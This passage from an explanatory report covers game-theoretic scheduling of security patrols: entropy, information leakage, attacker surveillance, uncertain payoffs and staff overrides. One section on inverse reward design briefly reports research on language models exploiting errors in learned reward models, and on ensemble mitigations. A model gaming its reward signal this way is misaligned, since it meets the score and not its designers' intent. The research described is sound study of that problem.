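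| Dog teams | How the teams are placed | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Uniformly at random | −1.47 |
| 3 | By the game | 1.11 |
| 5 | By the game | 3.38 |
| 6 | By the game | 4.41 |

Six teams placed uniformly did worse than three placed using the game. With eight terminals, uniform placement of six teams guards each terminal 75% of the time. That is more than a minor terminal needs, but it leaves the most attractive one open a quarter of the time, and the attacker in this comparison always finds the best target.

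A similar test used the air marshals' week of real flights, again with made-up payoffs. The uniform schedule scored lower than the game's schedule in every region tested, and 19% lower in the largest.

The game's schedule was certain to rank first in these tests, because Jain and colleagues scored each schedule against an attacker who knows the coverage and responds to it perfectly, and the game's schedule is by definition the best one against that attacker. The useful result is the size of the gap. The 19% figure for the air marshals needs care, because adding the same constant to every payoff would change it without changing either schedule. The dog-team result is easier to interpret because it compares numbers of teams. By the model's measure, placing teams uniformly wasted more than half of them.

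### Measuring unpredictability with entropy

Uniform schedules are still a reasonable choice for an agency that has no idea what its adversary wants. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) presents a method for that situation, which makes patrols as unpredictable as possible without giving up too much of their other work.

They measure unpredictability with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a patrol has several options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

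H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A patrol that always goes to the same place has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally likely options give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. Entropy is also the minimum for the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer must ask to find out which option the patrol took. With four equally likely options, the observer can ask whether it was one of the first two, then whether it was the first of the remaining pair.

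The program first finds the highest reward a patrol could earn if nobody were trying to predict it. The agency then states what share of that reward it must keep, and the program finds the highest-entropy plan that keeps at least that share.

Suppose a surveillance drone earns a reward of 10 for a day over one region and 6 for a day over another. If it always flies over the first, it earns 10 a day and its schedule has no entropy. If the agency will accept an average of 9, the drone can fly over the first region on 75% of days and the second on 25%, for an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the agency will accept 8, the drone can split its days equally and reach the maximum of 1 bit. Giving up the first 10% of the reward therefore adds 0.81 bits of entropy, while giving up another 10% adds only 0.19.

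Paruchuri and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated drone patrols, each with 28 to 40 states. When the drone had to earn the full reward, its plan was completely predictable. When it could give up half the reward, three of the four algorithms they tried reached the maximum entropy.

Unpredictability reduced rewards more for teams. In one simulation, two drones that couldn't communicate had to fire at the same side of a road to destroy a landmine, and they were penalised heavily if they chose different sides. Random choices made such mismatches more likely. Over three time steps, a team that had to keep 90% of its reward reached a weighted entropy of only 1.06, compared with 3.62 for a team that could give up half. With a smaller penalty for mismatches, the drones could randomise more for the same loss of reward.

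Paruchuri and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the drone's odds and current state but has unknown aims. Entropy suits that case because it treats every correct guess as equally harmful, which becomes a drawback once the agency knows something about its targets. In the two-target example, moving from a 60/40 split to 50/50 raises entropy only from 0.97 bits to 1, but it raises the defender's expected loss from 2 to 3. The no-repeat rule with five equal roads keeps 2 of the 2.32 bits available each day, or 86%, but an attacker can still be sure that one road is unpatrolled.

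An agency that monitors entropy should calculate it from what an observer could know on the day. If patrols repeat the cycle A, A, B, A, B, an analyst who counts only the share of days at each target gets 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. But someone who knows the previous five days can predict the next day's patrol with certainty, so its entropy for them is zero.

### What one patrol reveals about the others

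Even if each day's draw is independent of the last, an attacker who sees one patrol can learn something about the others that day. Suppose two patrols protect four targets, and each target needs cover half the time. A daily coin toss could decide whether the patrols guard targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. An attacker who sees a patrol at target 1 would then know that targets 3 and 4 are unguarded.

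The defender could instead choose among all six pairs with equal probability. Each target is in three of the six pairs, so it is still covered half the time. But after seeing a patrol at target 1, the attacker knows only that the other patrol is at target 2, 3 or 4, with a one-in-three chance of each.

If an open target is worth 1 to the attacker and a guarded one is worth 0, an attacker with no information expects 0.5 under either plan. With only two pairs, an attacker who can check target 1 is certain to find an open target. With six pairs, the attacker expects 1 when target 1 is open and 2/3 when it is guarded, or 5/6 on average. Using six pairs cuts the attacker's gain from checking by a third. It eliminates the gain if the attacker can't strike the target it has just checked, perhaps because the surveillance would attract attention. The other three targets are then equally likely to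 be open as one another, whatever the attacker sees.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) showed that the usual way of drawing a roster can produce the weaker kind of plan. The method, called comb sampling, lines up the targets end to end and gives each a length equal to its coverage probability. Here the line is two units long, one for each patrol. The program picks a random point in the first unit and the point one unit further along, then guards the two targets at those points. If the targets are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the program can only choose 1 and 3 or 2 and 4.

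In general, comb sampling uses at most one more plan than there are targets. Using so few plans simplifies computation and doesn't hurt the defender in the basic model, which counts only coverage. The simplest way to make the patrols less predictable is to shuffle the targets before each draw. In the example, shuffling makes all six pairs equally likely.

A more thorough remedy is to find the plan with the maximum entropy among the plans that give the required coverage. Unlike the drone method, which trades reward for unpredictability, this keeps every target's original coverage, so the defender's expected payoff against an attacker who has no leaked information stays the same.

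### Guessing where the leak is

If an agency knows which target the attacker can observe, it can do better still by changing how often it covers each target. Xu and colleagues (2015) give an example with two patrols and four targets. If the attacker hits target 1 or 2, the defender gets 1 if the target is covered and −2 if it isn't. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. If the attacker can't observe any target, the best plan covers targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 0.

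The table shows the defender's payoff under three plans. The column for target 2 extends the example to an attacker who watches a target the agency didn't expect.

| Plan | No leak | Attacker can see target 1 | Attacker can see target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Use all six pairs, with the same coverage | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Always guard 1, and vary the second patrol | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.44 |

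The third plan is best if the attacker watches target 1, because a patrol is always there and seeing it reveals nothing. But the defender loses 0.33 with this plan if nobody is watching, and it is the worst of the three if the attacker watches target 2. The six-pair plan is never the worst, and choosing it doesn't require a guess about the leak.

Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off in larger tests. They used randomly generated games with 20 targets and 10 patrols, as well as payoffs from Los Angeles airport, simplified to a zero-sum game against one type of terrorist. A leak from a single target hurt the defender substantially. In the random games, a plan tailored to the leak lost about half as much as comb sampling. When any target might leak, shuffling and maximum entropy came close to the tailored plan's result and took seconds to run, while the tailored plan took about three minutes.

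In *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) then tested what happens when the defender is wrong about the leak. The tailored plan beat maximum entropy only when the defender knew which target leaked. Maximum entropy did better when the defender had the wrong target, or when the attacker had tricked it into guarding against a leak that didn't exist.

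The same paper proves that some leakage is unavoidable when an agency uses all its patrols. If an attacker learns whether a target is guarded, and the answer wasn't already certain, the odds that at least one other target is guarded must change, because a patrol can't be in two places at once.

### Patrols that move through the day

Leakage is a particular concern for patrols that travel, because a ranger's morning position limits where they can be by the afternoon. Xu and colleagues (2017) describe a small park with four areas and two rangers, where a program mixes three daily routes to get the coverage it wants. An attacker who checks one particular area in the morning can always identify an area that will have no ranger in the afternoon. Only one route puts a ranger in the checked area that morning, and it leaves two areas open later. If no ranger is there, the rangers must be on one of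 the other two routes, which both leave the same area open. The attacker needs to know only this about the routes, and the paper cites reports that some poachers do watch rangers before deciding where to go.

In the simulations, each park had nine areas and two patrols. An attacker could see some of the areas at the start of the day and strike at the end. Under maximum entropy, the first sighting became less useful as the day went on, because the patrols had more ways to get from one place to another. With nine time steps, the attacker gained little even from seeing six areas at the start. Under a standard scheduling method that mixes few routes, seeing more areas helped the attacker more.

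In their air marshal simulations with 100 flights, the standard method mixed an average of 53 different plans, while the maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different plans in 100,000 draws. The standard method also performed worse as the marshals covered a larger share of flights, because each plan then included more flights and fewer plans were enough to reach the required coverage. Adding marshals could therefore make the schedule easier to predict.

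Finding the maximum-entropy plan is computationally intractable for moving patrols in general, but Xu and colleagues found fast methods for a small number of patrols and for marshals on round-trip flights. By January 2018, a version was being tested for possible use in the air marshals' scheduling software.

These simulations all used zero-sum games, in which extra information can never hurt the attacker. In games that are not zero-sum, a leak can help the defender, for example by steering an attacker towards a target where an attack would do less damage. An agency would need to know the attacker's preferences well to rely on that.

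### Attackers who see very little

The opposing view is that most attackers don't learn enough about patrols for unpredictability to matter. Surveillance takes time and risks arrest, and some patrols are hard to see. An agency that plans for an attacker who knows the exact patrol odds may waste some of its patrols if the attacker has watched for only a few days.

In a zero-sum game, the standard plan is already safe against a less informed attacker, but the defender might gain more by exploiting the attacker's ignorance. In *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) studied how large this gain could be when the attacker sees a limited number of patrols and assumes that the observed frequencies are the true odds. They compared a "lazy" defender, who ignores this limit and uses the standard plan, with an ideal defender who knows exactly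 how many patrols the attacker has seen.

They scaled the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1 and proved that the lazy defender's disadvantage is at most on the order of

√(ln(*mdk*) / *k*)

where *m* is the number of patrols, *d* is the number of targets each can cover at once, and *k* is the number of observations. The disadvantage shrinks as the attacker sees more, and it doesn't depend on the total number of targets. That matters for the air marshals, who have far more flights than staff.

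The result gives only a weak guarantee for a realistic period of surveillance. With one patrol that covers one target at a time, the full bound in the proof is about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.17 after 1,000, on a scale with a range of 2. Actual losses can be much smaller, as the two-target example shows. The table gives the best plan against attackers who have seen one, two or three days of patrols, and the loss from using that plan if the attacker knows the odds.

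| Days observed | Best share of time at A | Expected loss if the agency is right | Expected loss if the attacker knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1.98 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 71% | 1.73 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 61% | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| Enough to know the odds | 60% | 2 | 2 |

The gain is noticeable only against an attacker who has watched for two days. An attacker who sees the patrol once at A and once at B concludes that the split is even and strikes A. The attacker chooses B only after seeing the patrol at A on both days, so the defender can put extra time at A. But the defender would have to know that the attacker watched for exactly two days. If the defender is wrong and the attacker knows the odds, the defender loses twice as much as it hoped to gain. The standard 60/40 plan loses 2 in every row of the table.

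This is a good argument against designing schedules around a guess at how long attackers watch, but patterns and leaks still matter. Blum and colleagues assume that each observation is an independent draw and that the attacker learns nothing about the patrols on the day of the attack. An attacker who watches for ten days learns little about a 60/40 random draw but sees a five-day cycle twice. An attacker who already knows the possible pairs of patrols needs to see only one patrol on the morning of the attack to infer the other.

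### When limited surveillance hurts the defender

Blum and colleagues also show that their result fails when the two sides have separate payoffs. Their counterexample has the same structure as the earlier tie-breaking example, in which 50/50 coverage was supposed to earn the defender 5 because an indifferent attacker would choose the first target. An attacker who has counted an odd number of patrols won't be indifferent, because one target will have had fewer. Each target is equally likely to be that one, so the defender's average payoff is 0.

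The usual remedy, shifting one percentage point of coverage, does little here. After 101 observations, an attacker who goes by the count will still choose the target the defender doesn't want attacked about 42% of the time, so the defender averages about 0.8 instead of 4.9. Shifting five points raises the average to about 3.1, because the attacker is more likely to notice the difference. An agency that wants to steer an attacker must therefore make the difference large enough for the attacker to notice.

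An attacker might also learn nothing about the odds. Game theorists usually treat this as a game in which both sides choose at the same time, and they look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the two-target example's equilibrium, the attacker strikes A one-third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, so the defender loses 2 wherever it sends the patrol. The defender's equilibrium strategy is the same 60/40 split as before.

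Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved that this agreement extends to many games with separate payoffs, namely those where a patrol that can cover a group of targets could also cover any part of that group. In those games, the best plan against an attacker who observes the patrol odds is also an equilibrium plan against one who doesn't, so the agency doesn't have to decide which kind it faces. The airport checkpoints meet the condition because each one covers a single road.

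Air marshals are among the hardest patrols to observe because they wear plain clothes, but their schedules don't naturally meet this condition, since a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one patrol must guard either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The defender would much rather face an attack on target 1 than on target 2, and the attacker never finds 3 or 4 worth attacking. If the attacker knows the odds, the patrol should spend half its time at 3 and 4, because guarding 1 and 2 any more would make target 2 the better choice for the attacker. If the attacker can't see the odds, spending less time at 1 and 2 achieves nothing, so the patrol should always guard them.

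Such cases seem to be rare. In the researchers' experiments, the two plans conflicted in very few games with a single attack, even when the condition didn't hold. They conflicted much more often when an attacker could strike several targets at once.

### How to choose

The choice depends first on what the agency knows about its adversary. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues use entropy methods when nothing is known and a Stackelberg game when there is partial information, in *Coordinating randomized policies for increasing security of agent systems*. Most agencies have at least partial information, since they can rank their targets by the damage an attack would do. They should use the game to set the coverage and then use maximum entropy, or simply shuffling, to turn that coverage into plans. In the model, this second step does not leave the defender worse off, although crews may find it harder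 to work with thousands of different plans than with fifty.

Making coverage more even than in the game's solution is harder to justify, but it can be worthwhile for targets that the solution leaves unpatrolled. One such target is C, added earlier to the two-target example, which is worth 1.5 to the attacker when open. If the agency requires 5% of patrol time at C and takes it from A and B in the best proportions, the expected loss rises from 2 to about 2.17, while entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.20 bits. The extra loss may be acceptable if the agency suspects it has undervalued C. By comparison, moving from 60/40 to 50/50 increased the expected loss by six times as much and added almost no entropy.

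An agency should plan around a specific leak only if it has good evidence of one, such as a checkpoint that drivers can see from a public road long before they reach it. Guarding that place all the time, or never, removes the information, but the agency should first calculate how much the change would weaken security if attackers are watching somewhere else.

The agency also needs to check the schedules that crews actually follow, because supervisors may mistake a run of repeats for an error and remove it. If a patrol chooses randomly between two targets each day with a 60/40 split, it should repeat the previous day's target about 190 times in a year, give or take 20. A count of 150 would suggest that someone is avoiding repeats. The agency can then give an analyst the past schedules and ask for the most profitable attack on each day, using only what an outsider could have seen by then. If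 those attacks would have gained clearly more than the model predicts, the schedule has a pattern that attackers could find too.

Checking a schedule for patterns will not catch misplaced patrols. Under the procedure GAO described in 2016, IRIS could find a pattern in the air marshals' schedule, but the staff's earlier choices still determined whether marshals were on the right flights.

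## Allowing for errors in the stated values

Suppose the agency in the two-target example says that a successful attack on an unguarded B would cause a loss of 4, but the true figure is 7, and the attacker knows it. The software still sends the patrol to A 60% of the time. The attacker goes to B and expects to gain 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 1 = 3.8, so the defender loses 3.8 instead of the 2 that the software predicted. Tossing a coin each morning to choose the target, which is the best plan given the true figure for B, would have limited the loss to 3.

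Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2017) point out in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* that an algorithm's optimal strategy is only as good as the game it receives. In this example, the 60/40 plan becomes worse than a coin toss once B's true cost exceeds about 5.7. Overstating B's cost is harder to notice. If its true cost is 3, the defender still loses 2, as predicted, but the correct figure would have reduced the loss to about 1.6.

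The tests in which ARMOR's schedules beat uniform ones couldn't reveal this kind of failure, because they scored every schedule with the same payoffs the software had used for planning.

The effect of an error also depends on whether it is in the attacker's value or the defender's. If the attacker gains 7 from an open B but the defender loses only 4, the attacker still goes to B, and the defender still loses 2 under the 60/40 plan. The extra damage in the first case therefore comes entirely from the agency's mistake about its own loss.

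### Tests on the deployed models

Pita and colleagues tested how ARMOR's checkpoint schedule responds to the probabilities of two attacker types. With two checkpoints to place, the best strategy stayed the same as the probability of one type went from 0.1 to 0.9, and changed only at the extremes.

This is probably because the second checkpoint had already deterred one of the two types. Making that type more common reduces attacks but doesn't change the best way to prepare for the other type. This reasoning doesn't hold at the extremes. If the deterred type never appears, the police no longer need to deter it, and if it is the only type, any schedule that deters it will do.

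The result is reassuring about type probabilities in that game, but other games can have a sudden jump in the middle of the range. The test also did not vary the payoffs, so it does not show what happens if the police misjudge a road's value.

The Boston simulations of missed and extra patrols used coverage errors of up to 0.1 or up to 0.2 at each target. In these simulations, PROTECT's plan increased its lead over the plan for a perfectly rational attacker. An and colleagues report that both plans did worse as the errors grew, but PROTECT's stayed ahead at every value of λ they tried.

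Errors harm the rival plan more because it leaves several targets tied as the worst for the defender. If five targets are tied and each one's coverage is equally likely to be above or below the plan, there is a 97% chance that at least one is below it, and a rational attacker will look for the weakest. If the errors are spread evenly up to 0.1 either way, the least covered of the five will be about 0.07 below the plan on average. With a single worst target, as in most of PROTECT's plans, errors in the two directions roughly cancel out.

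This test covers mistakes in carrying out a schedule, not in valuing the targets. The Boston simulations included errors in the attacker's payoffs but not in the Coast Guard's.

### Planning for the worst value in a range

One remedy is to ask experts for a range instead of a single number. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, give each of the attacker's payoffs a lowest and a highest value. For any coverage plan, the program then works out which targets the attacker might choose:

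1. It calculates the lowest and highest expected payoff that each target could offer the attacker.
2. It finds the target with the best lowest figure. The attacker can be sure of getting at least that much.
3. It keeps every target whose highest figure reaches that level, because the attacker might prefer any of them.

The program scores each plan by the defender's worst result among the remaining targets and looks for the plan with the best score. Suppose the attacker's gain at an open B is between 4 and 7. If the patrol spends 45% of its time at A, the attacker expects 3.5 there and between 1.25 and 2.6 at B. The program can then exclude B, because no value in the range would make it the better target for the attacker.

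The published method assumes that the defender knows its own payoffs, but it also works if the harm to the defender from a successful attack on B and B's value to the attacker vary together between 4 and 7. The worst case is then 7, and the best plan is 50/50, which loses 3 wherever in that range the true figure falls. If the original figure of 4 was right, the defender loses 3 instead of 2.

In 200 randomly generated games, Kiekintveld and colleagues found that allowing for errors in the stated values had only a small downside. Their algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact solver needed for 300. However, it assumes that any patrol can protect any target, which isn't true of air marshals, who have to fly complete tours.

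### Giving each value a probability

Worst-case planning treats 7 as the only value that matters, even if the experts think it very unlikely. In *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe instead give each of the attacker's payoffs a probability distribution. Nobody has an exact method for solving such games. Their most practical approximation draws thousands of possible attackers from the distributions and works out which target each would choose. It starts with no coverage and adds a little at a time, always to the target where it helps the defender most.

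If every cost between 4 and 7 is equally likely in the two-target example, the best plan puts the patrol at A about 55% of the time. Its average loss is 2.74, compared with 2.90 for the 60/40 plan and 3 for the even split.

The best plan depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its range. If an attack on B can only cause a loss of 4 or 7, the best plan is 60/40 until the chance of 7 passes 56%, and then it jumps to 50/50. Few experts could say whether the chance is above or below 56%. Experts would also have to give many more numbers for distributions than for single values.

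Kiekintveld and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2013, using games in which the attacker's payoffs followed known distributions. Treating the average of each distribution as the exact value did poorly in every kind of game they tried. *Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games* likewise reports that standard methods are very sensitive to uncertain payoffs and give the defender poor results.

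Intervals did best when the distributions were uniform, and sampling did slightly better when they were bell-shaped. The comparison slightly favors intervals, since the researchers tried eight widths in each setting and kept the best, while an agency would have to choose a width without knowing which would work best.

### Minimising regret

A third method is to choose the minimax regret plan, the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what the defender loses with its chosen plan and what it would have lost with the best plan for the true values.

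Suppose the patrol spends a share *c* of its time at A, somewhere between 50% and 60%. If B costs 4, the attacker chooses A and the defender loses 8 − 10*c*. The best plan would have lost 2, so the regret is

8 − 10*c* − 2 = 6 − 10*c*

If B costs 7, the attacker chooses B and the defender loses 8*c* − 1. The best plan would have lost 3, so the regret is

8*c* − 1 − 3 = 8*c* − 4

More time at A reduces the first regret and increases the second. Both are 0.44 at *c* = 5/9, or about 56%. Costs between 4 and 7 produce less regret than that.

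| Method | Time at A | Loss if B costs 4 | Loss if B costs 7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the stated cost of 4 | 60% | 2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Plan for the worst cost | 50% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Treat all costs as equally likely | 55.4% | 2.46 | 3.43 | 0.46 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 55.6% | 2.44 | 3.44 | 0.44 |

The regret plan needs only the range, yet here it almost matches the plan that uses probabilities. However, it loses 3.44 instead of 3 in the worst case.

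Worst-case planning can do much worse than this when one target is bad for the defender whether or not a patrol is there. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one patrol and three targets. If target 1 is attacked, the defender loses 7 without the patrol there and 6 with it. At target 2, the patrol turns a loss of 6 into a gain of 5, and at target 3 it turns a loss of 5 into a gain of 3. The defender knows very little about the attacker's payoffs, which could fall anywhere in the same wide ranges at all three targets.

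The worst-case plan keeps the patrol at target 1 all the time, because no other plan can limit the loss to 6. Its largest regret is 11, which occurs if the attacker goes to target 2, where a patrol would have made the most difference. The regret plan splits the patrol's time 34%, 44% and 22%, which lowers the largest regret to 6.2 and raises the worst possible expected loss only from 6 to 6.66.

Regret takes longer to compute than a worst case. The program finds the plan with the least regret over a sample of possible payoffs, searches for the payoffs that would give that plan the most regret, adds them to the sample and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues' version took about ten minutes for 50 targets, which is fast enough for an airport, but it would be too slow for thousands of flights.

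### Deciding what to ask next

An agency can also use regret to decide which of its estimates are worth improving. In Nguyen and colleagues' procedure, the program picks a target, and an expert says whether the attacker's reward and penalty there are above or below the midpoints of their ranges. Each answer halves a range. The program then recalculates the regret, and the process repeats until the regret is low enough or the budget runs out.

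In the two-target example, the program would ask whether B's value is above 5.5. Either answer cuts the largest regret from 0.44 to between 0.20 and 0.22. A third target, C, might be worth between 1 and 1.9 to the attacker when open. Relative to its size, C's value is more uncertain than B's, but asking about it would waste the expert's time. The attacker can always expect at least 2 from A or B, so no answer about C could change the schedule.

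The most thorough way to choose a question is to calculate, for each target, the average drop in regret over the four possible answers. With five targets, this was about 20 times slower than the alternatives, and with 20 it was impractical. A quicker rule is to pick the target where regret would fall most if the answer ruled out the payoffs causing the largest regret. With 20 targets, this rule reduced regret significantly faster than asking about random targets and took only 8% longer to run.

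All these tests used generated games and simulated answers, so they don't show how well real experts can answer such questions. In *Making the most of our regrets*, by Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, researchers and Ugandan wildlife officials later adapted the approach to parks.

### When the best plan depends on a tie

A very small error can also matter if it breaks a tie. Ties are common in these games, as Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) explain in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*. If the attacker strictly preferred one target, the defender could usually improve the plan by moving patrols there from targets the attacker had rejected, until another target became equally attractive.

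The standard solution assumes that the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favour. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove how much usually depends on that assumption. They call the defender's best plan unstable if the attacker has another equally good response that would leave the defender worse off. They fix the attacker's payoffs, draw the defender's at random from any continuous distribution, and show that, with probability 1, the best plan is one of two kinds:

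- It involves no randomisation.
- It involves randomisation and is unstable.

The proof first shows that a best plan that requires randomisation must lie on a boundary where the attacker is indifferent between at least two responses. It then shows that such a plan is stable only if the defender's expected payoffs from those responses are exactly equal, which has no chance of happening when payoffs are drawn at random.

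In the two-target example, the best plan is still 60/40 if the defender loses 7 at an open B but the attacker gains only 4. Under that plan, the defender loses 2 if the attacker chooses A but 3.8 if the attacker chooses B. Bulinski and colleagues also prove that very small gaps of this kind are unlikely when payoffs are drawn from a wide range.

The usual remedy, a small shift in coverage, still works if the shift is large enough for the attacker to notice. When the patrol spends 59% of its time at A, the attacker prefers A by only 0.15. To allow for misjudgements of up to 0.5, the patrol should spend just under 57% of its time at A, which raises the expected loss to about 2.33. That increase seems reasonable to avoid a loss of more than 3.5.

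Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because two responses that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. This exempts the original two-target example and PROTECT's model of Boston, but not ARMOR, which has separate payoffs for attacker and defender. The theorem also doesn't formally cover most security games, because it assumes that every combination of patrol plan and target has its own payoff, not just that each target has one payoff when covered and another when uncovered. The reasoning about ties still suggests that an agency with separate payoffs shouldn't trust a plan that depends on the attacker breaking ties in the defender's favor.

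### Treating the stated objective as evidence

The published interval, distribution and regret methods all treat the defender's own payoffs as exact. They were not designed for an agency that has misjudged its own losses, the mistake that caused the damage when B's cost was 7. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a paper from AI research, addresses this kind of mistake. It proposes that an AI system should treat the objective its designer wrote down as evidence about what the designer wanted.

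Designers usually write an objective with certain conditions in mind and check that it works there. The method assumes that they are more likely to choose an objective if it leads to good behaviour in those conditions:

P(stated objective | intended objective) ∝ exp(β × *V*)

Here *V* measures how well the resulting behaviour meets the intended objective in the conditions the designer considered. The parameter β sets how reliably the designer chooses well, much as λ does for an attacker. The system then uses Bayes' rule to infer which intended objectives could explain the stated one. When conditions change, it plans cautiously across all the plausible objectives.

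In the paper's main example, a designer writes an objective for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt, and doesn't consider lava. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the objective literally, it may walk straight through. With inverse reward design, the robot treats the objective as giving no information about lava, and a cautious planner routes it around.

The same could happen with patrols. Suppose the loss at B is either 4 or 7, with equal probability, and staff choose which figure to enter by comparing the schedules that each produces with one patrol. With β = 1, they have a 73% chance of entering 4 if the true loss is 4, and a 31% chance if it is 7. If they enter 4, the probability that the true loss is 7 falls from 50% to 30%.

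Now suppose they made the choice when the agency had two patrols, which guarded A and B all day. Either figure would have produced that schedule, so their entering 4 is not evidence of B's true cost, and the probability of 7 stays at 50%. If one boat later breaks down, a program that treats 4 as the true cost will switch to a 60/40 split and may lose 3.8, while a cautious program would choose 50/50 and lose 3.

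This caution can be excessive, because a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider will also avoid useful things. The method also needs a list of possible intended objectives, and it can't recover one that isn't on the list.

Later researchers have mostly tried to get better evidence from designers. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan's *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate objective for each environment, then infers one that explains them all. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, has designers choose between candidate objectives and selects the questions that should be most informative. He and Dragan's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for situations where the current objective is likely to fail, so that the designer can correct it early. A patrol agency could do something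 similar by showing its staff, in advance, the schedule for a day when a boat is missing.

Developers of language models face a related problem, because they often train a model to maximise a score that another model has learned from human judgements. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, found that using several scoring models, and either maximising the lowest of their scores or penalising disagreement between them, made it harder for the trained model to exploit errors in any one of them. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues showed in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that this doesn't remove the problem, because the scoring models can all make the same mistake.

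### What each method assumes

| Method | What the agency has to supply | Whose values can be wrong, as published | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over ranges | A low and a high figure for each value | The attacker's | Weaker results when the worst value is not the true one |
| Probability distributions | A distribution for each value | The attacker's | Poor protection against values judged unlikely |
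| Minimax regret | A low and a high figure for each value | The attacker's | Slow to compute; a somewhat worse worst case |
| Inverse reward design | Possible objectives, and the conditions in which staff chose the stated one | The defender's | Can avoid anything unfamiliar |

For an agency with a few dozen targets, minimax regret is probably the best starting point, because it needs no probabilities and helps staff decide which estimates to check. The ranges should cover the agency's own losses as well as the attacker's payoffs, even though that goes beyond the published method. An agency with thousands of targets may have to settle for worst-case planning, which is much faster.

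None of these methods works well if the true value is outside those it covers. If the loss at B is really 10, the 50/50 plan loses 4.5 and the regret plan loses 5.1, while the best plan would have lost 3.7. The methods are also designed for honest mistakes, so they offer little defence against an adversary who falsifies the information.

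## Fitting the schedule to the staff who carry it out

Staff can undo a good plan by changing the schedule after the solver produces it. Suppose the supervisor in the two-target example dislikes sending the patrol to B and moves it to A on a quarter of the days when the program picks B. The patrol now spends 30% of its time at B instead of 40%, and the attacker's expected payoff from attacking B rises from 2 to 2.5. The program still predicts a loss of 2 because it assumes that the patrol goes where the draw sends it.

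Some changes to the schedule are unavoidable. Police get tips that aren't in the model, and officers who stop to make an arrest miss their next train. The deployed systems therefore let staff change the schedule, and their designers had to decide how easy changes should be.

### Forced and forbidden checkpoints

ARMOR gives the airport police three ways to constrain a schedule, which Pita and colleagues meant for exceptional cases, such as specific intelligence about one road:

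- A forced checkpoint has to appear at a given place and time.
- A forbidden checkpoint can't appear there.
- An at-least-one rule names several time slots and guarantees a checkpoint in at least one of them.

The paper's example has two checkpoints to place among three locations. A and B are highly valuable, and C is worth much less. The program might use A and B together 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. If an officer forbids a checkpoint at C, only the plan with A and B is left, so the program always uses it. The last two rows of the table extend the example to checkpoints that an officer requires, assuming that the program scales up the probabilities of the remaining plans in proportion.

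| Constraint | A and B | A and C | B and C | Chance of a checkpoint at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| C forbidden | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C forced | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| A forced | 82% | 18% | 0% | 18% |

With C forbidden, the schedule is completely predictable. This does little harm if it happens once and no outsider knows, since the two valuable locations both have a checkpoint that day. But if officers forbid C every Sunday, anyone who watches for a few Sundays will learn that C has no checkpoint that day.

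Forcing a checkpoint at A cuts C's chance of getting one from 30% to 18%, even though A already had an 85% chance. The second checkpoint usually goes to B.

A rule requiring at least one checkpoint a day can help an attacker predict later checkpoints. Suppose a road has an independent 50% chance of a checkpoint in each of three time slots, and an officer requires at least one. An attacker who knows the rule and sees no checkpoint in the first two slots can be sure of one in the third. If there is a checkpoint in the first slot, the rule is already met and the other two remain uncertain.

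ARMOR alerts officers if they force a combination that the program would almost never choose, or forbid one that it would choose very often. The alert doesn't block the change, because the officer may have information that the program lacks.

The alerts that Pita and colleagues describe would probably miss the problem in their own example. Forbidding C removes two combinations with only a 15% chance each, but leaves a schedule with no randomness. Pita and colleagues leave these subtler interactions to future work. A better alert would compare each location's coverage before and after the change, over a month as well as a day.

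Officers can also change the odds without entering a constraint, by generating a new schedule when they don't like the first. If they redraw once whenever the schedule includes C, the chance of a checkpoint there falls from 30% to 9%. If they keep redrawing until the schedule leaves C out, the effect is the same as forbidding C, but it doesn't trigger an alert.

### Why officers rarely overrode ARMOR

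In December 2009, more than two years after ARMOR's launch, Pita and colleagues wrote that officers rarely used their power to change its schedules. They gave no figures.

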